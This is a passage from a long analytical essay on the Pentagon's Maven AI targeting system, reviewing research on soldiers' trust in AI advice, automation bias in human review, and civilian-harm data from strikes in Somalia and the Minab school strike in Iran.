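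Wrong strikes are hard to discover because the weapon destroys much of the evidence. A photograph taken afterwards may show a collapsed building but seldom shows who was inside. Someone also has to investigate, and the US military opened no formal investigation after the strike on the van at Barisha. If Maven did detect the van, its users could have remembered the night as a success.

Another obstacle in Ukraine was that the Americans passed on points of interest but the Ukrainians did the shooting, so US staff probably depended on Ukrainian reports or later images to learn what had been at each location.

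### Judging the programme by its speed

General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it began working with Maven, judged progress by how efficient targeting became. Probasco writes that Kurilla held Cukor and Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work at the corps, to this standard rather than to development milestones. This left the team free to change direction, and it is a sensible way to avoid paying for features that nobody uses.

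Efficiency can rise either because the software's labels improve or because staff check them less. If staff cut the time they spend on each proposed target from 90 seconds to 45, they review twice as many an hour with the same software. A commander who sees only the hourly total cannot tell which caused an increase.

Officials still cite the number of targets struck as proof that the system works. According to Harper, Stanley said in September 2026 that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, about 340 a day, and spoke of "magic on the battlefield". The total does not show how many of those targets were wrong. In the interview by Bateman and Manson, Bateman pointed out that in earlier wars the Pentagon had mistaken numbers such as body counts for a sign that it was winning.

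### Learning where the software fails

Some of the trust in Maven had a better basis. Soldiers told Probasco and her team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they told the developers, who quickly improved its performance across weather conditions. The corps worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, timed to fit its regular exercises.

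These soldiers had sound reasons to trust the software, because they had learned something specific about when it was weak and had seen that someone would fix it. Exercises can also provide the feedback that is missing in war, because the organisers know where they put the practice targets and can count how many the software missed.

What soldiers learn in this way can go out of date, though. Retraining changes the model and may make it worse at something they rely on, just as further training on drone images made Liezenga and colleagues' detectors worse at views from the ground. Conditions in a war may also change too fast for a 90-day cycle, but overnight retraining, which Maven's contractors did for Ukraine, leaves users little time to learn what has changed.

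### When everyone uses it

Once a tool is widespread, people may rely on it even if they don't trust it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used for analysing data. If those systems are no longer available, an officer who distrusts Maven may have no alternative. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes officers' ability to approve the use of technologies they don't trust as a serious problem.

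The Pentagon official who announced in September 2026 that the number of users had doubled since January gave a simpler explanation, which was that people sign up once they have seen the system's power. "Everybody wants this", he said, according to Harper. Much of the demand is probably genuine, since the system saves its users a lot of tedious work. But people who join now see a finished, popular product, and few of them will have seen the flickering boxes in Somalia.

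Lushenko cites research showing that people sometimes trust AI "by proxy", because they have watched others use it. He expects this effect to be strong in the armed forces, where leaders set the culture for their subordinates. Some of those leaders helped build Maven. Manson told Hendrix that many people from the project have returned to the Pentagon under the second Trump administration and are pushing the department to adopt more AI.

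When people adopt the system because their colleagues have, the number of users is a poor measure of its quality. If most of 100,000 users adopted it for that reason, their adoption adds little evidence to what the first few thousand learned by testing it.

### What officers say they would trust

Few studies have asked military officers about their trust in such systems. Brookings' *Trust but verify*, Lushenko's plain-language account of his own research, notes that earlier studies of Australian and Korean soldiers were more descriptive than experimental, so they could not show what causes trust.

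For his experiment, Lushenko surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55. Each read nine invented scenarios in which the Army used a new AI technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy, and rated their trust from 1 to 5. The scenarios varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how many civilians died and who regulated it. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.5 is neutral.

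| Feature of the scenario | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest level of precision | 0.70 |
| Middle level of precision | 0.62 |
| Lowest level of precision | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on the officers' trust. The officers also trusted the technology more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and trusted it less when it carried out strikes with full autonomy. It made little difference whether the technology was on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China or Russia had it too.

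Several officers explained their answers. One wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" for strikes without a human to hold accountable. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Yet the officers' average trust was mildly positive except in the scenarios with the most civilian deaths, where it fell below neutral.

The officers also adjusted their trust in sensible directions. But Lushenko's scenarios specified how precise the technology was and how many civilians it had killed, which Maven's users often don't know. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what officers would want to know before trusting a system, but much weaker evidence of how they come to trust one in practice. Lushenko reports that senior British officers in a 2025 study weighed largely the same considerations.

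Younger officers seem to combine enthusiasm with doubt. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Cadets who thought AI had many beneficial uses outnumbered those who disagreed by 88 percentage points, compared with 73 points among the public. But on balance the cadets disagreed, by 7 points, that AI was more accurate than humans, while the public agreed by 27.

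Some of the gap may reflect timing rather than military training. The public answered in 2022, before chatbots had made AI's mistakes familiar to millions of people.

Kahn and colleagues also tested how people respond to advice. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their answer. In some rounds they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in others that testing and training were still under way.

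The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. It hardly mattered to them whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. Reading about the testing made almost no difference to the public. The researchers see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's.

In the experiment, the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the adviser described as "tested" was no more accurate than the other. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but the cadets were responding to a claim about testing that they could not check. A commander is in much the same position when told that a model has passed an accreditation scheme whose required score is secret.

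### Users who reject correct advice

People can also trust software too little. They may reject an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Lushenko notes that sceptical users may intervene so often that they lose the benefit of the software.

In the easier rounds of Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, and members of the public did so in 45.1 percent. Both groups switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice far less often, in 3.9 and 9.0 percent of trials respectively. The researchers conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

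The rejection figures are probably much too high. The researchers write that they looked at cases where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but the number of trials suggests that they included nearly all the AI's advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in about 44 percent of rounds, or about 520 times. The analysis covers 516 trials. If it includes cases where the AI agreed with the first answer, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer when the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. Since about half of the advice was correct, the rate would be close to 50 percent if people simply seldom changed their minds.

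The researchers acknowledge that someone may also keep an answer out of confidence in their own judgment, without distrusting the software. The experiment therefore shows that participants were reluctant to change their answers, but can't establish how much of that reluctance was aversion to algorithms.

The operators in Somalia had good reason to distrust the software, since more than half of its detections were wrong. But if they had kept it disconnected, they might not have found the person in the bushes.

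Rejecting correct information can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. This is not a clear case of distrust, though, because the crew may have misread the system's data. The system recorded the plane climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

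## How trust weakens human review

Human review is a person's check of a machine's label or proposal, with the power to reject it. How much protection it gives depends on how often the person rejects the wrong ones:

wrong approvals = wrong proposals × chance that the reviewer accepts a wrong one

If the software proposes 100 wrong targets, a reviewer who rejects 80 percent of them approves 20, while one who rejects 40 percent approves 60. In both cases, officials could truthfully say that a person had approved every target.

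Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to overlook what it fails to report, instead of checking for oneself. It causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong output, such as by approving as a target a shed that the detector has labelled a launcher. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert, such as by overlooking a child near the launcher because the detector drew no box around her. The formula counts only errors of commission.

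Better software produces fewer wrong proposals, but it can also make reviewers less careful. In a hypothetical case, reviewers reject 80 of 100 wrong proposals and approve 20. If engineers then cut the wrong proposals to 50, but reviewers relax and reject only half of them, wrong approvals rise to 25. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of experiments, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A commander therefore can't assume that a model that makes half as many mistakes will halve the number that get past reviewers.

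### Seeing the machine's answer first

An analyst looking at an unlabelled picture has to work out what the object is. If the software has already labelled it "rocket launcher", the analyst may ask only whether it could be one, and a blurred rectangle on the back of a truck often could. The review is then no longer an independent check. For example, if the software mislabelled 100 objects, an analyst might recognise 80 of the errors when judging the pictures without labels, but drop half of those objections after seeing the labels. The analyst would then reject only 40 of the wrong labels, and 60 errors would get through.

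Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured how readily people give up a judgement when a machine contradicts it. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they said which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which randomly agreed with theirs half of the time. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

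The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible. No participant learned during the task whether they or the robot had been right.

| | University sample | Online sample |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
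| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online sample, people ended up doing worse than chance when the robot contradicted them. This can happen even though the advice was random, because if someone is right 65 percent of the time, a machine that contradicts them at random is wrong in 65 percent of those cases.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants who saw an animated humanoid that talked and gestured reversed 67.9 percent of the answers it disputed. Those who saw an inert machine whose verdicts appeared in a text box reversed 65.1 percent. Analysts also work with plain text labels, so a plain interface is unlikely to keep them from trusting the software too much.

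When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement was random and so was no evidence that they were right. An analyst whose first guess happens to match a wrong label could similarly report it to superiors with more confidence than the image justifies.

The reversal rates probably overstate how often trained analysts would change their answers. Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to make people unsure, and they point out that it doesn't model military procedure. Participants had to rely on memory because the symbol was gone, whereas an analyst can look at the launcher again. The task is closer to deciding whether a pickup belongs to a militia, which often can't be settled from the picture alone. The results are more worrying for that kind of judgement, because participants who were less sure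 of their first answer were also more likely to abandon it.

Working with a machine may affect people's judgment even after they stop using it. In the third of three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its characteristic error after the researchers removed the AI. Their error rate did not fall, and the bias spread to ambiguous images. The researchers suggest that participants had learned a new classification rule from the AI's output. An analyst who has spent a year accepting a detector's labels may therefore make some of the same mistakes even in unlabelled images.

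### How soldiers compare with the public

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the aircraft-identification experiment on about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft, and changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. Kahn and colleagues later repeated the experiment at West Point.

This figure measures how much advice influenced people, not automation bias, because the advice was right about half of the time. Most participants also had little skill at the task. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Those who got all five right later changed their answers on an AI's advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

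People who knew a little about AI were the most easily swayed by its advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. With other characteristics held constant, the estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, 25 percent around the middle and 16 percent at the top. The estimate for the top is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

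Kahn and colleagues compared West Point cadets with members of the public of similar age and education, using the easier rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong. After adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI and practice scores, they estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. This counts against Horowitz and Kahn's defense of using the public. They had argued that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect these personnel to differ from anyone else.

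Those percentages count people who switched to a wrong answer, but not those who were wrong from the start. Like the analysis of rejected advice, this one seems to include people whose first answer already matched the suggestion. During practice, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the experiment were about as accurate, then out of 100 wrong suggestions, the cadets would have made the same mistake on their own in 23 cases and switched to it in about 8, for a total of 31. The public would have made it on their own in 48 cases and switched to it in about 18, for a total of 66.

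This rough estimate suggests that most wrong approvals would come from people who couldn't tell the aircraft apart on their own, and that automation bias would add more. Better training in recognising aircraft, or a sharper picture, might therefore help as much as any warning about trusting machines. However, practice rounds had no time limit, so first answers in the experiment were probably worse than those in practice.

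Even the cadets are an imperfect substitute for analysts. They took a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit, while an analyst may be in the tenth hour of a shift. An experienced analyst should be better at the task but may also have accepted thousands of correct labels from the same program, and people check less after that kind of experience. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission.

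Soldiers don't defer to machines on every question. *Robots in the moral loop* describes a field study of AI and human advisers on ethical decisions in military scenarios. Participants often doubted that a program could understand morality, and none of those with the robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. But people often misjudge what has influenced them, and someone who distrusts a computer's ethics may still trust it to recognise a tank.

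### What people miss outside the box

Cues that show where to look, such as a box or an arrow, can greatly help people find targets. In *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi sensory cues* (2013), 60 people searched several screens for targets, sometimes with sound cues, touch cues or both. With both, they searched over 43 percent faster, missed 86 percent fewer targets and made over 77 percent fewer false reports than without cues.

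Trust becomes a problem when the system marks only some of the things that matter. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) had eight civilians and eight Army personnel search for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain projected on three walls of a room. The participants wore glasses that simulated a helmet display. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines.

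One trial in ten also included a nuclear device near a tank or a soldier. The researchers made it stand out from the background more than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took priority. The arrows helped participants find the tanks but drew attention away from the nuclear device, which no arrow ever pointed to. Participants were more likely to detect targets they expected, regardless of priority.

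The effect was weaker when the symbols appeared over the target's real position than when they stayed in a fixed part of the display. A detector's boxes sit on the object itself, so they belong to the type with the weaker effect. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, again found that marks drew attention away from unexpected targets, and that the size of the effect depended on how reliable the marks were.

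*Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (Nicoll, 2024) reports less consistent results from a video game in which participants watched a scene and clicked on threats. In the first experiment, rare threats appeared repeatedly, and marking the common threats produced only a trend towards missing more of the rare ones. In the second, a rare threat appeared only once for each participant, and those who had seen common threats marked missed it more often. A third experiment, in virtual reality, gave a similar result when the marks were useful, but useless marks did little harm. People who encounter rare threats repeatedly may learn to keep looking for them, which would matter for training analysts.

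Whether boxes help overall depends on how much attention they take from everything else. In a hypothetical set of 100 launchers, an analyst without boxes would find 80, and the detector marks 60. With boxes, the analyst confirms all 60 marked launchers. If the analyst still finds 70 percent of the other 40, the total rises to 88. If that rate falls to 50 percent, the total is 80, the same as without boxes, but all the missed launchers are now of kinds the detector can't recognise.

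In targeting, an object that the detector leaves unmarked may be a person whose presence makes the attack unlawful or unwise. A detector cannot label a person as a civilian if its list of classes has no civilian category, and KIIT-MiTA's list has none. A reviewer who concentrates on whether the launcher in the box is real may pay less attention to a family walking along the edge of the picture.

Wrong proposals are likewise easier to miss when they are rare, because people who do not expect to find something tend to stop looking sooner. If 95 percent of proposals are correct, a reviewer handling 80 an hour sees four wrong ones, or one every 15 minutes on average. As the detector becomes more accurate, the average time between wrong proposals grows.

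### Forty-five seconds

Manson reported a senior officer's estimate that he could make 80 decisions an hour with Maven, which leaves 45 seconds for each, compared with 30 an hour without it, which leaves two minutes. The Army's ambition of 1,000 decisions an hour among 20 people would mean 50 each, or 72 seconds per decision, if all 20 did nothing but decide. If five of them made the decisions while the others managed data and weapons, each would have 18 seconds per decision.

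An analyst can check a detection box against a clear picture of a tank in much less than 45 seconds. Checking the evidence behind a language model's summary can take longer. If the summary draws on 30 earlier detections and each takes five seconds to check, the analyst needs two and a half minutes before considering who else is near the target.

The campaign against Iran seems to have had a slower average pace. Officials counted 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 14 an hour around the clock. A single team handling them all would have had more than four minutes for each, and several teams shared the work. But reviewers would have had less time per target in the busiest hours, and they also spent time on proposals they rejected, which the count leaves out.

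Kraus quotes an officer from Manson's book who described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This is the most direct public testimony about the experience of reviewing Maven's output. Review may have become a formality, but someone carefully reviewing an excellent detector would also accept nearly everything. To distinguish the two cases, an outsider would need to know how many wrong labels the officer saw and how many of them he rejected. It is also unclear from the quotation whether he was confirming labels or approving attacks.

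Experiments give mixed evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely more on a machine. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants with less time did not rely more on an aid that was 85 percent reliable, but they were more accurate without it and so had little reason to rely on it. Some earlier studies with much tighter deadlines and more reliable aids found that the aid made up for the lack of time, probably because participants had to rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with more obscured pictures.

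An organisation can also build reliance on automation into its procedures. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid, and add that established practice favoured the automatic settings. The crews' trust in the machine was therefore partly a result of military policy. Kahn and colleagues argue that if staff using modern systems are under standing orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders rather than with the operator's bias.

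### What might make review stronger

Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the machine's label is probably not enough by itself to prevent overtrust. Participants in both the drone and the aircraft experiments answered before they saw the machine's answer, and many then abandoned their own. Holbrook and colleagues mention a study on planning healthy meals in which steps that made people think harder reduced overtrust. They suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the machine's advice appears, or showing the advice only on request, but they tested neither.

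A stricter version would lock the reviewer's first answer and send every disagreement to another person. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and the reviewer independently rejects 80 of those and mistakenly rejects 90 of the 900 correct ones, the other person has to settle 170 disputes. At 80 decisions an hour, looking at each unlabelled picture for 20 seconds would also take about 27 minutes of every hour.

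Hiding the boxes altogether would remove the help they give in searching. A compromise is to mark the places worth examining without naming what is there. *Errors in visual search*, an eye-tracking study of people looking for one letter among others, found that marking every possible location reduced misses, mainly by leading people to look at places they would otherwise have skipped. The benefit would be smaller in drone video, where nobody can list every possible location in advance.

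Software can also adjust its marks according to where the reviewer is looking. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) reports that military mission commanders performed better and scanned their displays more efficiently with cues based on live eye tracking, in a realistic simulation of a drone command centre. A follow-up, *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026), found that cues using more than one sense worked better than visual cues alone, though its participants had military training but were not mission commanders. These are among the few recent experiments with military participants. Their results are encouraging about errors of omission, but they did not test whether people accept wrong recommendations. The equipment adds cost, and *Eyes on the Mission* cites studies in which very conspicuous cues annoyed people or worsened their performance.

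To make errors less rare, supervisors could add proposals they know to be wrong, called seeded errors, and record whether reviewers reject them. Airport security services already do something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. The experiments on marked targets give some reason to think this would help, since people found expected targets more often, but none tested seeded errors in targeting.

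Seeding would measure a reviewer's chance of accepting a wrong proposal, the factor in the formula that nobody outside the military knows, even if it did nothing for reviewers' attention. If a reviewer accepts 10 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated chance is 20 percent, with a plausible range from about 10 to 34 percent. At four seeds an hour, a reviewer would need 12.5 hours to get through 50, and the seeds would take up three minutes of each hour. The seeds have to be realistic, because reviewers who can recognise them will reject them and go on accepting real mistakes. The system also has to remove every accepted seed before it reaches anyone who could attack it.

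A second reviewer may add much less protection than expected. If two reviewers each accept 20 percent of wrong proposals and judge independently, both will accept only 4 of every 100 wrong proposals. But if the second reviewer can see that the first has approved a target and therefore accepts 80 percent of what arrives, 16 get through. Reviewers who learned from the same software may also share its mistakes. Hiding the first verdict would reduce the deference but not the shared mistakes.

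A second reviewer doubles the work, so 20 people making 1,000 decisions an hour would have 36 seconds for each review instead of 72. More real targets would also be rejected. If both reviewers have to approve and each independently rejects 10 percent of real targets by mistake, only 81 percent would be approved. Kahn and colleagues call for laboratory experiments on teams, which would be a better basis for staffing decisions than this arithmetic.

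Training has the most direct support from a military sample, because the cadets did better than the public. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to West Point, and they say they can't prove its training caused the difference. Cadets differ from other students in many ways, including motivation to take a military task seriously. When the researchers analysed the cadets and the public together, a person's score on the index of AI knowledge and experience did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice.

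In the nine-country results, people with a little knowledge relied on AI more than people with none, so a short course could make reviewers more trusting. But the results compare different people, so they can't show what happens when one person learns more. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that favours getting people to think critically about a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Practice on images with known answers, including many the software gets wrong, would fit this advice. It would take analysts away from operations, and they would have to repeat it whenever retraining changed the model's weaknesses.

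Slowing down gives reviewers time to use what they have learned, but time alone may not be enough. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments could think about the picture for as long as they liked, yet in most cases they still deferred to the machine when it disagreed with them. Extra time helps when reviewers have more evidence to consult, such as earlier video of the truck or an analyst who knows the village.

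Returning to two minutes per decision would mean 30 decisions an hour, which gives up the entire gain in the officer's estimate. A mobile launcher may also fire or drive away during the longer review. Commanders could instead divide the hour unevenly, for example by allowing 30 seconds for each of 60 easy proposals and 90 seconds for each of 20 hard ones. They couldn't rely on confidence scores to decide which are hard, because a detector can give a high score to a wrong identification. Sorting by type of target would be safer, with more time for pickups, houses and anything else that civilians also use. Decisions about fixed sites could wait longest, because a depot will normally still be there an hour later.

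## What the record of strikes shows about civilian harm

Supporters of recognition software argue that it protects civilians as well as saving time. Over a whole campaign, the effect on civilians depends on two quantities:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × average civilian deaths per strike

Better labels could lower the average number of civilians killed per strike by helping a crew notice a child or reject a wrong target. But armed forces also buy the software to find more targets faster, which tends to raise the number of strikes. If the average fell by a third and the number of strikes doubled, civilian deaths from strikes would rise by a third. The software might still have saved lives if the extra strikes replaced heavier shelling or stopped attacks on civilians, so a count of deaths from strikes doesn't show its overall effect on civilians.

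### The case for the software

One member of the Maven team says that better software would have prevented a mistaken US drone strike in Kabul, which was carried out without Maven. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at the city's airport, a drone crew followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours and then fired a missile at it. The strike killed ten civilians because the military had misidentified its target, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Seven of the dead were children, and the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group.

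Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, though easy to miss. A detector that marked every person might have made somebody look again, but missing the child was only part of what went wrong.

The main mistake was about who Ahmadi was and what he was doing. Officers suspected he was loading explosives, when he was probably loading containers of water. A detector could have labelled the car, the man and the containers correctly without helping the officers tell an aid worker from a bomber. A system that combined the video with other data might have shown that one of his stops was an aid group's office, if someone had entered the address.

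Software can also find people analysts miss, as it did with the person hiding in bushes during an early raid. This protects civilians only if the crew treats an unexpected person as a reason to wait. At Barisha, the software reportedly found a van that people had overlooked, and US forces attacked it.

Supporters also expect fewer attacks on friendly forces. In September 2016, more than a year before Maven reached Somalia, a US strike hit the city of Galkayo. Somali officials said it killed 22 local soldiers and civilians, according to Airwars. A shared map of friendly positions could prevent some such errors. The map would help more than object recognition, because an allied militiaman without a transmitter looks much like an enemy fighter from the air. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of friendly-fire rates with and without Maven.

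The evidence for all three benefits is therefore individual cases and reasonable guesses. Marcus argues in *Is AI already killing people by accident?* that nobody will really know whether AI helps or hurts until the military studies collateral damage empirically. The closest thing to a public study so far covers Somalia.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. The Intercept and Airwars published the analysis together in November 2026, using Airwars' records, which go back to 2007. The two periods are divided at December 2017, when, according to Manson's reporting, the software reached Baledogle, an airbase where US special forces were stationed.

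Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the analysis, gives the figures in the first three rows of this table. The last row is derived from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
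| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi finds that civilian harm rose after Maven arrived, and says there is no evidence for advocates' claim that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher death rate per strike accounts for only about 19 of the 79 deaths. Shabibi notes that an increase in strikes is consistent with Maven's goals, which included finding more targets and speeding up attacks.

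The evidence that each strike became more dangerous is weaker. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk per strike had not changed, chance would produce a gap between the two rates at least this large roughly one time in four.

### What else changed in Somalia

The United States had also loosened its rules for strikes. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the Obama-era requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants (The Intercept, 2020). Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, writes that the new rules also moved approval away from the White House and let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes. Shabibi names these changes as other possible causes, along with greater use of private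 contractors.

An investigation backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism examined 884 air operations by the United States and its coalitions in four countries. The investigators linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept, according to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*. Looser rules could easily have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without new software.

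The increase in strikes also began too early for Maven to have started it. The Mail & Guardian reported that Amnesty International counted at least 35 strikes in 2017, which was already an increase, and at least 47 in 2018.

Because the rules changed in March and the software arrived in December, about nine months of the "before" period fell under the looser rules. Comparing only those months with the two years that followed would keep the main rules roughly constant. This could be done with Airwars' records, but those nine months probably had only about 30 strikes, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

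A longer baseline reverses part of the result. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* cites an earlier Airwars count of 67 US actions under Presidents Bush and Obama, with 59 to 157 alleged civilian deaths, and 276 actions in Trump's first term, with 134 to 174. Using the lower estimates, alleged deaths per action fell from 0.88 to 0.49. This isn't good evidence that Maven helped either, since Trump's term began almost a year before the software arrived, and the rules, tactics and fighting had all changed.

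The totals also depend on which reports a researcher accepts. New America, a Washington policy institute, counted 219 strikes and 6 to 31 civilian deaths in Trump's first term, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025). Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents that US forces confirmed or that Airwars graded as fairly well reported. The two periods Shabibi compares add up to 104 deaths in four years, more than Airwars' low estimate for the entire campaign, so Shabibi's comparison presumably includes weaker reports.

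According to a critique published by Hiiraan Online, Airwars sometimes infers a US role from general references to "international partners", although other countries' forces also operate in Somalia. Such cases would distort the comparison between the two periods if they were more common in one of them.

The military's own figures are not clearly better. The Nation's *Death From Above* describes a steady flow of US press statements in 2019 that said, in nearly identical wording, that the military assessed no civilians had been hurt. In 2025, US Africa Command stopped sharing even its casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). An analyst repeating the comparison with today's much-changed software would have many more strikes to study but less official information about each.

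The biggest gap in the record is the number of strikes that involved Maven, which Shabibi notes is still classified. If Maven contributed to 30 of the 153 later strikes, halving civilian deaths in those 30 would lower average deaths per strike across all 153 by only about 10 percent, and doubling them would raise the average by about 20 percent. Changes in the rules could hide either effect. Maven's share of strikes may have been small at first, because its first users in Somalia disconnected it.

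Mistakes in Somalia also attracted little attention. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the war there was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Fewer outside observers would make it harder to measure whether the software helped.

The analysis is therefore good evidence against the claim that Maven's arrival visibly reduced civilian deaths in Somalia. It is much weaker evidence that Maven caused the rise, and the looser rules more likely explain most of it. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the quoted reply included no data. The Pentagon could test that claim by comparing strikes that used the software with others under the same rules.

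### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The best account of how this happened comes from two Bloomberg reports. The Los Angeles Times carried the first in June, as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), and the second in September. Both rely on unnamed people who described an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. Most later articles repeat these two reports, so they add little independent confirmation.

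Published death tolls for the school strike in Iran range from more than 150 to nearly 200. In March, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175 people had been killed, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. AFP's reporters could not reach the site to check any toll, according to its article *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026).

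In June, Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead, including an estimated 120 children. In September, it reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Airwars (2026), which updated its entry on 8 October, counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded at the school and the pharmacy next to it. Most of these figures are minimums, so a lower one doesn't contradict a higher one. The safest summary is at least 157 deaths, including at least 123 children.

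The school stood on land that was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 the images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and had been visible online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

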